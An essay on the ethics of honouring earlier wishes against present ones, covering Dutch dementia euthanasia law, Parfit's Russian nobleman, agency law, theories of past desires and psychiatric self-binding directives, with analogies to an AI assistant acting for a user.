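Ending a person's life at her request is still a crime in the Netherlands, punishable by up to twelve years in prison. Since 2002 the Euthanasia Act has exempted doctors who report what they did and meet six requirements of due care. The doctor must be satisfied that the request was voluntary and well considered, and that the patient was suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must also have informed her about her prognosis, agreed with her that no reasonable alternative existed, consulted an independent colleague, and performed the procedure with due medical care.

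Under a separate clause, a doctor may carry out a written request from a patient aged sixteen or over who can no longer express her will, provided she wrote it when she could reasonably judge her own interests. The six requirements then apply *mutatis mutandis*, "with the necessary changes". The clause does not oblige doctors to act, and they rarely use it. Of the 947 cases of euthanasia involving dementia that doctors reported between 2012 and 2019, Buijsen counts 14 that were based on a written directive.

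The regional review committee found that Arends had not acted with due care. According to the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *KEY POINTS*, it judged that the directive did not clearly take the place of an oral request. Since death is irreversible, Arends should have adopted the more restrictive reading. The committee also thought she should have stopped when Mrs Cornel sat up. Someone who cannot decide about euthanasia may still be able to decide that she does not want a needle in her arm, even if she does not know what it is for. The committee objected to the hidden sedative because Arends had used it to deprive her patient of the chance to resist.

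A disciplinary board then reprimanded Arends, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Arends had said that she would have gone ahead even if Mrs Cornel had said she did not want euthanasia, because such statements were no longer significant given her dementia. The first board rejected this as a general principle and held that patients with dementia can still refuse.

Prosecutors charged Arends with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder, though they asked the court not to punish her. The district court in The Hague acquitted her on 11 September 2019. It reasoned that if Mrs Cornel had wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the moment herself, her directive would have had no purpose. Requiring her to confirm it orally when she could no longer understand the question would also have made it pointless.

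On 21 April 2020 the Supreme Court endorsed the acquittal and set aside the disciplinary decision. Its procurator general had brought both appeals to clarify the law, and, as the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) explains, such rulings do not change the outcome for the people involved. In its English summary, the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) sets out the main rules for advanced dementia:

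- The written request must specifically ask for euthanasia in the situation where advanced dementia has left the patient unable to express her will.
- The doctor may interpret the request in the light of other circumstances that show what the patient intended, as well as its wording.
- The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, which can happen even if she has no other illness.
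- Her words or behaviour can still rule out euthanasia if they show that her actual condition is not the one she wrote about.
- The doctor may give medication beforehand if the patient might react irrationally or unpredictably.

Buijsen adds that a patient without unbearable physical suffering must have made clear in her request that she would find the dementia itself unbearable.

After the ruling, the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees issued guidance under which a contrary sign may count as withdrawing or changing the request if the patient gave it while she could still express her will. Once she has lost that ability, Buijsen explains, a doctor can no longer automatically take her statements as a withdrawal. They are still evidence of how she is living, and a doctor who ignored them could miss that she wasn't suffering.

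A contented patient like Margo therefore could not receive euthanasia under Dutch law, whatever she had written. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* argues that, morally, doctors should follow the directive even then, but acknowledges that many Dutch doctors would protest; 220 of them had placed a newspaper advertisement declaring that they would never perform euthanasia on someone unaware of it.

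Buijsen thinks the Supreme Court gave poor reasons for its ruling. Read literally, the Act's phrase about being unable to express one's will fits only a patient in a deep coma, and Mrs Cornel often expressed hers. The Court relied on parliamentary papers some twenty years old. It did not mention human rights treaties, which require a state that allows euthanasia to protect people who cannot choose it freely and with full understanding. Buijsen concedes that the Court may still have found the best interpretation. The ruling settles how Dutch doctors may use a directive without explaining why an earlier self should have this power over a later one.

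### Whether Mrs Cornel had become someone else

Wijsbek and Nys divide that remaining problem into questions of identity, foresight and authority. On identity, they accept that Mrs Cornel was no longer the same person, because on Derek Parfit's psychological view she had too few memories linking her to her earlier self. They even doubt that she was still a person, since she did not recognise herself in the mirror. But she was still the same human being, and they think that is enough. If humans were essentially persons, a human being could cease to exist before dying, and a new one would appear in the same body. The earlier Mrs Cornel had worried about this human being, whatever her mental state.

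This shows that the directive applied to the right individual, but it does little to show that it bound her. We let people decide what happens to their bodies after death partly because a corpse, unlike Mrs Cornel, cannot be frightened. If only a living body connected her to the person who wrote the directive, we need a further reason to let that person decide.

Vulliermet and Kenis (2024), in *That was just your life*, dispute the claim that the earlier person has gone. They recount the case of Mrs G., who had dementia, did not speak and no longer interacted with her husband. She improved greatly on an anti-dementia drug, which suggests that the self can persist even when it seems to have disintegrated. If that is true of other patients, it supports treating the directive as their own, but it also makes it harder to dismiss what they say now as the reactions of a human being who is no longer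 a person.

### Whether she could foresee life with dementia

Wijsbek and Nys report that the philosopher Emily Walsh calls dementia a transformative experience. This is L. A. Paul's term for experiences, such as becoming a parent, that change the standpoint from which a person judges them. Someone who cannot imagine enjoying children's television may come to enjoy it once she has dementia. This adds to Dresser's doubts about foresight.

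Wijsbek and Nys reply that people can learn a good deal about dementia without having it. They can talk to relatives in the earlier stages, watch how people behave in the later ones, and read novels about the disease. Mrs Cornel had seen it at close quarters and expected to be miserable in a nursing home. By nearly everyone's account, she was right. (One doctor did testify that she had seemed cheerful when he saw her.)

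Other people, like Vogelstein's Jane, refuse to live with dementia no matter how it would feel. Wijsbek and Nys quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who thinks that being happy with the *Teletubbies* would be the culmination of the horror.

People who begin to use a wheelchair often find life better than they had feared, because they reassess it and revise what they want from it. Wijsbek and Nys argue that someone with severe dementia cannot make this "response shift". They quote Ron Berghmans's remark that when you would be most likely to change your mind, "you don't have enough mind left to change". Like Jongsma, den Hartogh distinguishes losing one's values from giving them up, as Saul did when he became Paul.

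A patient can become happier with her surroundings even without revising her standards, so a directive based on expected misery may still rest on a mistake. Vulliermet and Kenis argue that such mistakes are likely because popular accounts tend to present the most severe forms of dementia as the whole condition. Wijsbek and Nys include novels and films among the sources they recommend. In the film *Still Alice*, a professor with Alzheimer's records instructions for her later self to end her life. Vulliermet and Kenis point out that when she finds the recording, she has just been helping her daughter rehearse a play and seems quite happy.

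### An experiment on how people imagine dementia

Volhard, Jessen and colleagues (2018), in *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video*, tested how much such pictures affect treatment choices. They recruited 278 healthy women aged 19 to 89 in and around Bonn, and randomly assigned 185 to imagine having advanced dementia and 93 to imagine being physically frail but mentally unaffected. Each woman then rated, from 0 to 4, how likely she was to want life-sustaining treatment in five medical emergencies. The treatments were antibiotics for pneumonia, surgery for an aneurysm, a feeding tube, chemotherapy that might add a year of life, and artificial nutrition in a coma.

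Imagining dementia made the women in that group less willing to accept treatment than those who imagined being too frail to eat or wash without help. Averaged over the five cases, the difference was 0.34 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.59.

Volhard and colleagues then randomly split the dementia group in two and showed each half a different six-and-a-half-minute film, both taken from the same documentary about one woman. One film showed what she could no longer manage, with relatives describing what she had lost, and the other showed what she could still do. The participants then rated the five treatments again. Those who had seen the more positive film were now more willing to accept treatment, by an average of 0.45 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.74).

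The difference was clear only for antibiotics and aneurysm surgery, where treatment usually leads to full recovery. Before the film, the women had on average been undecided about these two treatments. They were more sceptical about the feeding tube, chemotherapy and nutrition in a coma, and the choice of film made no significant difference to their ratings of these. Ratings before the film strongly predicted ratings after it, so most of the variation between the women remained.

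The experiment shows that a few minutes of film can sway people who have not made up their minds about a treatment. It does not show that the positive film corrected a mistake, because every group watched a film and the negative one may have caused part of the difference. Nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The women were rating imaginary cases, not revising real directives. Mrs Cornel had years of experience with the disease in her family, which may well have made her view harder to change.

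People may also want different treatment when they are ill from what they wanted when healthy. As evidence, Volhard and colleagues cite a prospective study by Ditto and others on the effects of a hospital stay. They recommend that people regularly reconsider their directives. That would help catch changes of view in people who are still competent, but a person could reaffirm a directive every year with the same wrong idea of dementia.

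### Whether the earlier self may decide

Even if Mrs Cornel was still the same person and had foreseen her condition correctly, her carers had to ask whether her earlier decision had authority over her. Wijsbek and Nys agree with Dworkin that her critical interests survived her loss of competence, and point out that doctors already honour advance refusals of treatment.

They disagree with Dworkin about killing. In their view, a doctor who treats a patient against her directive violates her autonomy, but a doctor who declines to end her life does not, because nobody has a right to be killed. They admit that a contented patient with a euthanasia directive would present a painful dilemma, but argue that Mrs Cornel did not. She was suffering unbearably, so concern for her well-being supported the same course as respect for her autonomy.

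But that conclusion depends on setting aside what she said. Her answers to Arends did not support euthanasia, and a patient's suffering does not by itself permit a doctor to kill her without a request. The request had to come from the directive, which was ambiguous about who was to judge the time. Wijsbek and Nys reply that she did not understand what euthanasia was, so nothing she said could confirm or cancel her request. That seems right, but as the review committee noted, she might still have understood enough to object to the needle. Wijsbek and Nys also sympathise with people who find it reprehensible to kill a conscious person who does not know she is about to die.

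They also claim that pleasant experiences give a person a reason to go on living only if she has made them part of her critical interests. But suppose a patient with severe dementia never wrote a directive or thought about the matter, and now enjoys her days in the garden. The claim implies that she has no reason to live until next week, which is hard to accept.

### Refusing food and drink

Euthanasia directives are not available in the United States, where some people instead write directives refusing food and drink by mouth once they reach advanced dementia. These directives raise a milder and more common form of the resistance problem, because a patient may still open her mouth when a carer holds up a spoon.

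Carers may also keep feeding a patient because her directive is unclear, as Margot Bentley's was. Pope and colleagues describe a similar case in Oregon. Nora Harris had refused artificial nutrition but had not mentioned feeding by hand. When her husband asked her care home to stop spoon-feeding her, it refused, and a court sided with the home, citing a state law that required it to offer adequate meals and help with eating. Pope and colleagues have helped to write a new form on which a person can state what carers should do if she later seems to want food. They give a four-layer argument for following such a directive.

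1. Revocation: to revoke a directive, a patient must understand what she is revoking and that she is revoking it. In advanced dementia she can understand neither.
2. Change of mind: this would require a new attitude to living with advanced dementia, or a new belief about it. Wanting a drink is neither.
3. Different persons: the patient is still the person who wrote the directive. Her family visits her as the relative they have always known, and will hold one memorial for her.
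4. Desires, choices and values: the wish to eat is a momentary desire, while the directive expresses choices and values that she considered carefully. These matter more in respecting her as a person, even if one rejects Dworkin's view that critical interests always prevail.

The points about revocation and change of mind are persuasive, but they only show that the directive is still in force. Carers can have good reasons not to act on an instruction that nobody has withdrawn. The case for feeding the patient can therefore start with her hunger. She wants food, a carer can easily give it, and she cannot understand why anyone would refuse. The committee's remark about the needle applies here too, since wanting a drink takes very little understanding.

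Pope and colleagues base the right to refuse food on bodily integrity, because feeding someone who refuses means forcing nutrition into her body. But a patient who willingly opens her mouth when a carer offers a spoon is not being forced. Pope and colleagues could answer that people own their whole lives and not just moments in them, so the person who wrote the directive may still decide how her life ends. But this answer relies on much the same idea as Dworkin's integrity view, and anyone who doubted that idea in Margo's case will doubt it here. Many carers are likely to side with the patient in front of them. Volhard and colleagues cite a survey in which about a quarter of carers and health professionals would disregard an advance refusal of treatment, chiefly because the patient seemed content.

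There are also reasons to follow the directive. Opening the mouth can be a reflex, in which case it expresses no desire. And if people cannot trust carers to follow their directives, some will end their lives while still competent, giving up time they would have valued. Pope and colleagues report two women with dementia who did so.

Minimal comfort feeding is a compromise in which carers give only as much food and drink as will prevent discomfort from hunger or thirst. Pope and colleagues claim that this avoids the conflict between then-self and now-self, since the patient's present need is met. It does so only if she wants nothing beyond relief. She may enjoy eating, and if she has an interest in living on, this way of feeding her does not protect it, because patients survive for weeks or a few months instead of the many months or years possible with fuller feeding. Pope and colleagues concede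 that a serious moral conflict remains, which is why they ask the author of the directive to address it in advance. Her answer leaves less doubt about what she wanted, though it can't show how much weight her carers should give it. (Some psychiatric patients write similar instructions to overrule a refusal they expect to make in a crisis.)

### What a click can mean

Suppose Ines has written a rule against making plans for the night before an early shift, and one evening she taps "accept" on an invitation for such a night. She may mean to revoke the rule, in which case her assistant should delete it. She may have come to care more about company than sleep without having thought about the rule, in which case the assistant should accept the invitation and ask whether she wants to keep the rule. Or she may be acting on a passing impulse. The assistant can then remind her of the rule and do as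 she asks, because the evening is hers, but it should leave the rule in place and not treat one tap as evidence of a lasting change in her preferences.

The tap looks the same in each case. Pope and colleagues' test for revocation suggests that the assistant should ask whether Ines remembers the rule and means to cancel it. Arends's argument that the patient's statements had lost their significance doesn't apply to Ines, because she is still in the period when, under the Dutch guidance, a contrary sign can withdraw even a formal written request.

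The review committee's advice to stop and reconsider when a patient seems to object is most useful where a mistake would be hard to undo. Ines can apologise and cancel a dinner, so her assistant need not question every tap. It should be slower to turn down a job or give up the lease on her flat because of a rule she wrote two years ago. It should also show her what it is about to do, because she cannot object to it declining an invitation she has not seen.

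## Parfit's Russian nobleman: a competent man who changes his ideals

Margo and Mrs Cornel could no longer reconsider their directives by the time anyone had to act on them. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Derek Parfit (1973) imagines a man who still can. He is a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man who asks for her consent as only "his later self".

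In middle age he loses his ideals. He asks his wife to consent to the revocation and says he releases her from her promise. In the later version in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) has the young man call his later self "corrupted", which makes it easier to take the young man's side.

Someone who uses an AI delegate is more like the nobleman than like a dementia patient. He is competent in middle age and can explain what he wants. He also entrusted his earlier instruction to his wife, who has to choose between what he told her then and what he tells her now. Ines's assistant faces the same choice if she wrote a rule two years ago and asks it tonight to ignore that rule. The comparison does not extend to her old refusals, which were habits rather than a decision like his.

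### Whether his wife is still bound

The obvious answer is that he can release her, because she made the promise to him. Parfit accepts that most of us believe this about any promise, as long as the person releasing us is of sound mind. If a friend makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs, you may refuse him when he does, but Parfit thinks this is only because addiction clouds your friend's judgement. He treats Odysseus, tied to the mast while the Sirens sang, as a similar case of extraordinary temptation, but the nobleman faces neither addiction nor any such temptation.

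It also doesn't help that the promise was about exactly this situation. Parfit compares the case to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If he later tells them to forget that order and retreat, they should retreat. Adding "and ignore me if I change my mind" to an instruction does not make it irrevocable.

Parfit concludes that the wife can believe she is still bound only if she thinks that, in some sense, the man in front of her is not the man she made the promise to. On Parfit's psychological view of identity, a person's connections of memory and character to her past can be stronger or weaker. After a great change, it can therefore be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self, much as historians divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union. Critics of dementia directives use a more extreme version of this idea when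 they say that the patient is a different person. The wife may feel that she has obligations to two people, and that giving in would betray the young man she loved and married. The young man is gone and cannot release her, so her promise is like one made to someone, now dead, to help his children.

Parfit doubts that people could use this kind of talk to escape their obligations whenever it suited them, since nobody would believe a man who blamed this morning's bank robbery on his past self. The wife, by contrast, sincerely believes that her husband has been replaced. Her sincerity does not make her right, and Parfit claims little on her behalf. He writes only that she "might plausibly regard herself" as not released, although Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, takes him to commend her refusal.

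Beck's main objection starts from a principle Parfit himself finds plausible, that nobody can bind someone else by a promise. If the older man is a different self, the young man was signing away land that somebody else would inherit. If he is the same self, he can release his wife from her promise. The wife's argument therefore works only if the two men are different selves when the husband tries to release her, but the same self when the young man signs away the estates.

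Beck notes that the wife will have changed too. He assumes that about twenty years have passed, and says that Parfit could remember very little of his own life from twenty years before. If the wife has also become a new self, the young wife's promise no longer binds her. More plausibly, both of them have changed in part, so she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his power to release her from it. The man she made her promise to had memories, projects and character traits besides his socialism, and he still has many of them. Beck adds that if losing his ideals amounts to the husband's death, she is now his widow, while the document requires the consent of his wife.

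The point about partial change seems the most damaging. The older man remembers the promise well enough to ask for release from it, and he will bear the loss if she refuses.

Readers may also side with the wife because they would like the peasants to have the land. Suppose instead that a young landowner who is proud of his rank signs a document leaving the estates to a cousin who will keep the land from the peasants, and makes his wife promise not to let him revoke it if he ever becomes a socialist. If he became one in middle age, few people would admire her for refusing him, although the promise is just as solemn and he has changed just as much. This suggests that much of what seems like loyalty to the earlier self is approval of what he wanted.

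### Revoking an agent's authority

The law deals with a simpler version of the wife's problem. A legal agent acts on behalf of another person, called the principal, and under that person's control. Under section 2356 of California's Civil Code, a principal can revoke an agent's power unless it is "coupled with an interest in the subject of the agency". A lender with a power to sell the borrower's property if the borrower defaults has such an interest, because the power exists to protect the lender.

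The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the common law, provides in section 3.10 that a principal can revoke an agent's authority whatever they have agreed. He may owe damages if he promised not to, but the agent can no longer act for him. Competence matters here, as it does for Parfit. In England and Wales, section 13 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets someone revoke a lasting power of attorney he has granted whenever he has the capacity to do so.

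Under these rules, the older nobleman gets his way if his wife is only his agent and withholds her consent on his behalf. He is competent, he has told her what he now wants, and her power does not protect any interest of her own. But the document may do more than appoint an agent. People can make gifts that they cannot take back and set up trusts that they cannot undo alone. If the document gave the peasants a right to the land, the nobleman could not take it away by changing his mind. His wife could then refuse her consent for the peasants' sake, without treating her husband as a new person.

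The same distinction applies to small matters. If Ines has her assistant promise her sister that Ines will babysit on Friday, Ines can later tell the assistant to cancel, but she may still owe her sister the evening.

The *Restatement* also bears on wishes that nobody has formally revoked. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority only if he reasonably believes, when he acts, that the principal wishes him to act that way, based on what the principal has conveyed to him. If Ines had told a human secretary two years ago to decline all dinners, and he had since watched her accept eight in a row, he would struggle to claim he reasonably believed she still wanted him to decline them. The *Restatement* treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so the rule applies to Ines's assistant only by analogy. The analogy is useful because the rule makes authority depend on the principal's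 wishes at the time of the act, as far as the agent can reasonably tell.

### Whether past desires count

Suppose the wife consents, so the decision returns to her husband. He still has to decide what to do with the land, and her consent doesn't settle whether his old desire gives him any reason to part with it.

The desire-fulfilment theory of well-being holds that a person's life goes better the more of her desires come true, which implies that she can benefit from fulfilling a desire she no longer has. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), gives the example of a six-year-old who decides he would like to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If he has lost all interest by fifty, hardly anyone would think he has a reason to take the ride. Brandt thought the problem of past desires so serious that he doubted whether maximising the satisfaction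 of someone's desires over a lifetime was an intelligible aim.

Parfit's treatment is less drastic. He observes that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. He may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still feels like swimming then. Once such a desire has gone, he can ignore it. Parfit thinks this is true of many desires that we have because we expect satisfaction from fulfilling them. The boy's wish for a roller-coaster ride is probably one of them. So is Ines's old wish for quiet evenings, since she never wanted to stay at home on nights when she would rather have company. If that is right, her assistant does not need to weigh most of her old refusals against her present wishes, because those refusals applied only while she still wanted quiet evenings.

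Other desires are unconditional. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him her ambitions. He comes to want her to succeed, though he knows he will never see her again and his concern will not last. He also imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are that Venice survive and that he help save it. He pays regularly into a preservation fund, but then a new passion takes over and he stops caring. If we give his past, present and future desires equal weight, and count strong desires for more the longer they last, it may be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he does not want to pay and never will again. Parfit finds this hard to accept. He says the same of his own wish to be a poet, which he held from age 7 to 24 and meant to apply even if other careers tempted him.

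The nobleman's desire to give away the land was unconditional, because he signed the document in case the desire lapsed. But Parfit also distinguishes losing a desire from changing one's mind about what is worth desiring. In most cases, someone who has changed his mind can rationally ignore the old desire, because it rested on a value judgement that he now rejects.

Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel to show that this applies to both the younger and the older self. A young man values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, and expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit thinks it would be irrational to make him give the later values equal weight if he now believes they are worthless. This reasoning supports the young nobleman, who has disregarded what his older self will want, and it equally supports the older man, since he too has to act on the values he accepts at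 the time.

It matters how the nobleman lost his ideals. He may have concluded that dividing the estates would leave the peasants worse off, or he may still think they ought to have the land but have grown fond of owning it. Parfit observes that someone who regards a change in himself as corruption still believes what he used to believe, even if he cares less about it. In the second case, the nobleman's present beliefs give him a reason to give up the land, and his wife can remind him of it without speaking for his earlier self.

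In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) discusses choices that change what a person wants. Suppose you know that if you marry you will prefer to be single, and that if you stay single you will prefer to be married. Bykvist argues that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to what you prudentially ought to do. The nobleman therefore need not ask how keeping the land would have looked to him if he had given it away and lived modestly ever since. The argument does not cover his disapproval as a young man, because he actually felt it. A delegate should likewise be wary of predicting how a person would feel about her life if she had never led it. A model might accurately predict what Ines would think of her new social life if she had stayed in her old routine, but the prediction would be of no use to her.

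Parfit's two distinctions have the advantage of setting old desires aside for a reason other than their age. They leave the poet's case open, because he never decided that poetry mattered less. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen outlines three general positions on past preferences that people who think morality is about satisfying preferences could reasonably take. He argues that each creates new problems.

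### Giving past selves a weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) tries to give past values weight in a decision without making them the only consideration. One of his examples, modelled on Parfit's Russian, is Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10 per cent of his payments to effective charities once he retires. Fernando likes the idea, but the choice is irreversible, and he expects that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

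Pettigrew suggests that in such cases he should treat himself as a corporate entity, made up of selves with different values. To choose between options, one takes a weighted average of their utilities for the past, present and future selves:

U(a) = w₁ · U_past(a) + w₂ · U_present(a) + w₃ · U_future(a), where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

If an option's outcome is uncertain, one uses its expected utility. For simplicity, suppose that the nobleman in middle age is certain what will happen if he gives the land away or keeps it. His younger self would rate giving it away at 10 and keeping it at 0. His present self rates them at 2 and 8. He expects to soften a little in old age and rate them at 4 and 6. If the present and future selves share equally whatever weight the past self does not get, the totals are as follows.

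| Weight on the past self | Give the land away | Keep the land |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.4 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

The choice flips when the weight on the past self passes 2/7, or about 0.29. But this threshold depends on how we measure the young man's enthusiasm. If he cared twice as much, so that giving the land away was worth 20 to him, the threshold would fall to 1/6. Bostrom, in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, says it is notoriously difficult to compare the strength of one person's preferences at different times, and adds the problem of how much a preference's duration should matter. The formula shows where the disagreement lies, but people who disagree about the nobleman can choose different numbers.

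Pettigrew therefore needs a reason to give the past self any weight. He argues that when a past self has made a sacrifice that benefits the present self, the present self may, and sometimes must, give weight to the past self's values, provided those values are themselves permissible. He draws on principles of fairness in H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls, under which people who benefit from the restraint of others owe them something in return. This gives the young nobleman little claim on the older man, who inherited the land and enjoys nothing that his younger self gave up. Ines may owe her earlier self more if two years of early nights earned her the savings she lives on.

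The appeal to sacrifice also helps with a challenge from Parfit. If we give weight to our past values out of modesty, because our present ones are no more likely to be right, we should give equal weight to the values of anyone else who is as likely to be right, and most of those people are strangers. A past self who made sacrifices has a claim that strangers lack, though by that test our parents may deserve more weight than our younger selves.

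Pettigrew's weights can give a past value some influence even when everyone knows the person has dropped it. This differs from weighting old data by age, which estimates what someone wants now.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aggregating the preferences of a person's "time-slices", as if she were a series of momentary selves. They think this raises difficult questions about how to weight the slices and ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person. They cite Christine Korsgaard, who argued in reply to Parfit that people have to think of themselves as unified because each has one body to act with and one life to lead.

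The objection has some force given how Ines decides. She can remember why she used to stay at home and ask whether those reasons are still good. If she thinks they are, they already affect her present utilities, and a separate weight for her past self would count them twice. If she thinks they are bad, she may wonder why they should count. Pettigrew could reply that companies act as one even though their members disagree. But a company's members can hear new evidence and change their votes, whereas the young nobleman cannot learn how the peasants fared on other estates or what his older self has found out about farming.

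Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, rather than aggregate a person's preferences over time. Such an assistant would sometimes put a person's values ahead of her immediate requests. It would also let those values change through reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. In the wife's position, it could remind the nobleman of his old reasons and ask what had changed. If he had thought about it and still wanted the land, it would help him keep it.

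The assistant's decision is harder if someone else caused the change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes of value. If neighbouring landowners had spent years frightening the nobleman out of his socialism, his wife would have a reason to hesitate that she wouldn't have if he had thought the matter through himself.

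## Self-binding directives in psychiatry: telling others to overrule a later refusal

People with bipolar disorder who ask in writing for a later refusal of treatment to be overruled usually know from experience what they will be like when they refuse, whereas the nobleman who asked his wife to refuse him could only guess what he would be like in middle age. During mania, a period of abnormally high mood and energy, a person may barely sleep, spend money she doesn't have and feel too well to think she needs a doctor. Afterwards she has to deal with the consequences, and she can expect another episode.

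A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, instructs others to overrule a person's later refusal in stated circumstances. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, it differs from other psychiatric directives in that the person consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment and cannot revoke that consent in the circumstances it covers.

Suppose Hanna has had three manic episodes that all began the same way. While she is well, she writes that the warning signs are three nights in a row with less than four hours' sleep, followed by large gifts of money to people she hardly knows. She wants her doctors to admit her to a ward she trusts and give her the drug that worked last time, for at most three weeks. She expects to tell them that she has never felt better and is going home, and she asks them to treat her anyway.

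### The Dutch scheme

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with explicit rules for such documents. It has had them since 2008, and the current version is in the compulsory mental health care act that came into force on 1 January 2020. If Hanna lived there, she would go through these steps:

1. **Drafting.** Anyone aged sixteen or over who can reasonably assess her interests in the matter may write a directive, together with the professional responsible for her care. It must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory care, the care itself and its maximum duration, and when that care must end. It must also give its own period of validity and name the relatives or friends to contact.
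2. **Checking capacity.** An independent doctor, or another expert of a kind the minister has approved, states whether Hanna is competent to make this decision.
3. **Signing.** Hanna, the professional and the institution's medical director all sign. Fivoor, a Dutch care provider, tells its staff to consult the director before drafting begins, so that a patient and her family do not put effort into a document he then declines to sign.
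4. **Using it.** The directive does not by itself allow anyone to treat Hanna by force. A public prosecutor has to apply to a court, with a statement from a psychiatrist who has not treated her for at least a year. According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, the judge tests whether she has a mental disorder, whether it creates a risk of harm to her or others, and whether the proposed care is a proportionate last resort.
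5. **Changing or revoking it.** The rules for drafting and signing apply again, including the check on capacity. Hanna can withdraw the directive when she is well, but not by tearing it up during an episode.

The fourth step, court authorisation, can defeat the directive's purpose. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, which compares research in three European countries, reports that it can take more than four weeks. Hanna could have given away her savings by then. Dutch law has a separate procedure for emergencies, but she wrote her directive so that people would act before an emergency. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012), discussing the earlier Dutch rules, argued that too much detailed regulation threatens the patient empowerment it is supposed to serve. A Dutch interview study, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that very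 few people complete a directive and that doctors rarely give compulsory care on the basis of one.

In May 2025 the Dutch government asked the president and procurator general of the Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) for advice on a draft reform. The draft's explanatory memorandum (*Memorie van toelichting*) proposes a shorter court procedure for patients with a self-binding directive. Doctors could begin temporary treatment once the prosecutor had applied to the court, if the circumstances described in the directive had arisen and the legal criteria for compulsory care were met.

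*Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that under Dutch law a person can also refuse psychiatric treatment in advance, but that doctors may override this refusal if she meets the criteria for compulsory care. Hanna's earlier wish therefore has most force when she asked for what the doctors would recommend. Doctors may need this power because other people may be at risk, but it makes the scheme a less pure example of respect for a past decision than it first appears.

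### What people with bipolar disorder say

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in autumn 2017. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder who gave usable answers, 719 (77 per cent) thought a "self-binding statement" was a good idea, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against.

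The survey also asked people to explain their answer, and 565 gave an explanation clear enough to analyse. Of these, 82 per cent were in favour. The undecided were much less likely to give reasons, so the rise from 77 per cent does not mean that thinking about reasons persuaded people.

Among those in favour, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking. Thirteen per cent mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment or reducing the risk of suicide, and 8 per cent mentioned benefits such as greater autonomy. One respondent already gives staff permission to detain her if necessary, and wrote that this "gives back the power to me".

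Half of the 65 opponents had practical worries. Someone might change her mind while well and forget to update the plan, or the plan might not fit the crisis that came. Forty per cent said their thinking when unwell could still be valid, and the same share saw the plans as a threat to rights or self-respect. One opponent wrote that she enjoys being manic, when she gets things done and moves her life forward, and that she is far more destructive when depressed. She suspected a psychiatrist would press her to agree to treatment for both.

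Her suspicion deserves attention because the Dutch scheme requires professionals to help write the directive and sign it. But she holds her view of mania on reflection, not as a symptom of mania, and a directive that expressed her values would cover only depression.

The headline figure should be read with caution. Only 5.6 per cent of the mailing list completed the survey or its version for carers, and the respondents were mostly white, female and well educated. The question opened with the statement that some people thought the idea was a good one. It was also about respecting an advance care plan in general and did not mention force, so someone who wanted doctors to respect her refusal of hospital could also have said yes. Still, many respondents had relevant experience, since 62 per cent of those who gave reasons had been in hospital for their mental health and 34 per cent had been detained.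 Detention was more common among supporters (36 per cent) than among opponents (25 per cent), which one would not expect if people supported the idea because they had never experienced compulsion.

Later research has also relied mainly on the opinions of the people involved. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) describes a project by four universities that reviewed the arguments and interviewed patients, relatives and professionals. The researchers concluded that the benefits of directives clearly outweigh the risks. In the Dutch interviews, people hoped for timely help, shorter periods of compulsion and a better relationship with their carers. They also worried that staff would be unable to find a directive in a crisis, would not follow it, or would let it go out of date. Such interviews do not show how often a directive prevents harm.

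### Why Hanna's earlier wish can prevail

In her directive, Hanna decided what should happen in this particular conflict and predicted her refusal, so nobody has to infer from her past behaviour what she would want. She has also been through three manic episodes and is planning for a fourth, so Dresser's objection that Margo could not know what dementia would be like has little force in her case.

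Hanna will also recover. A few weeks later she can tell her doctors that they acted too early, used the wrong drug or were right to ignore her, and she can rewrite the directive before the next episode, a chance Mrs Cornel never had. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients who had received involuntary treatment later thought it justified. This gives compulsion some support but is not enough by itself. Dworkin, for example, thinks a competent Jehovah's Witness is entitled to accept blood today even though he may regret it tomorrow.

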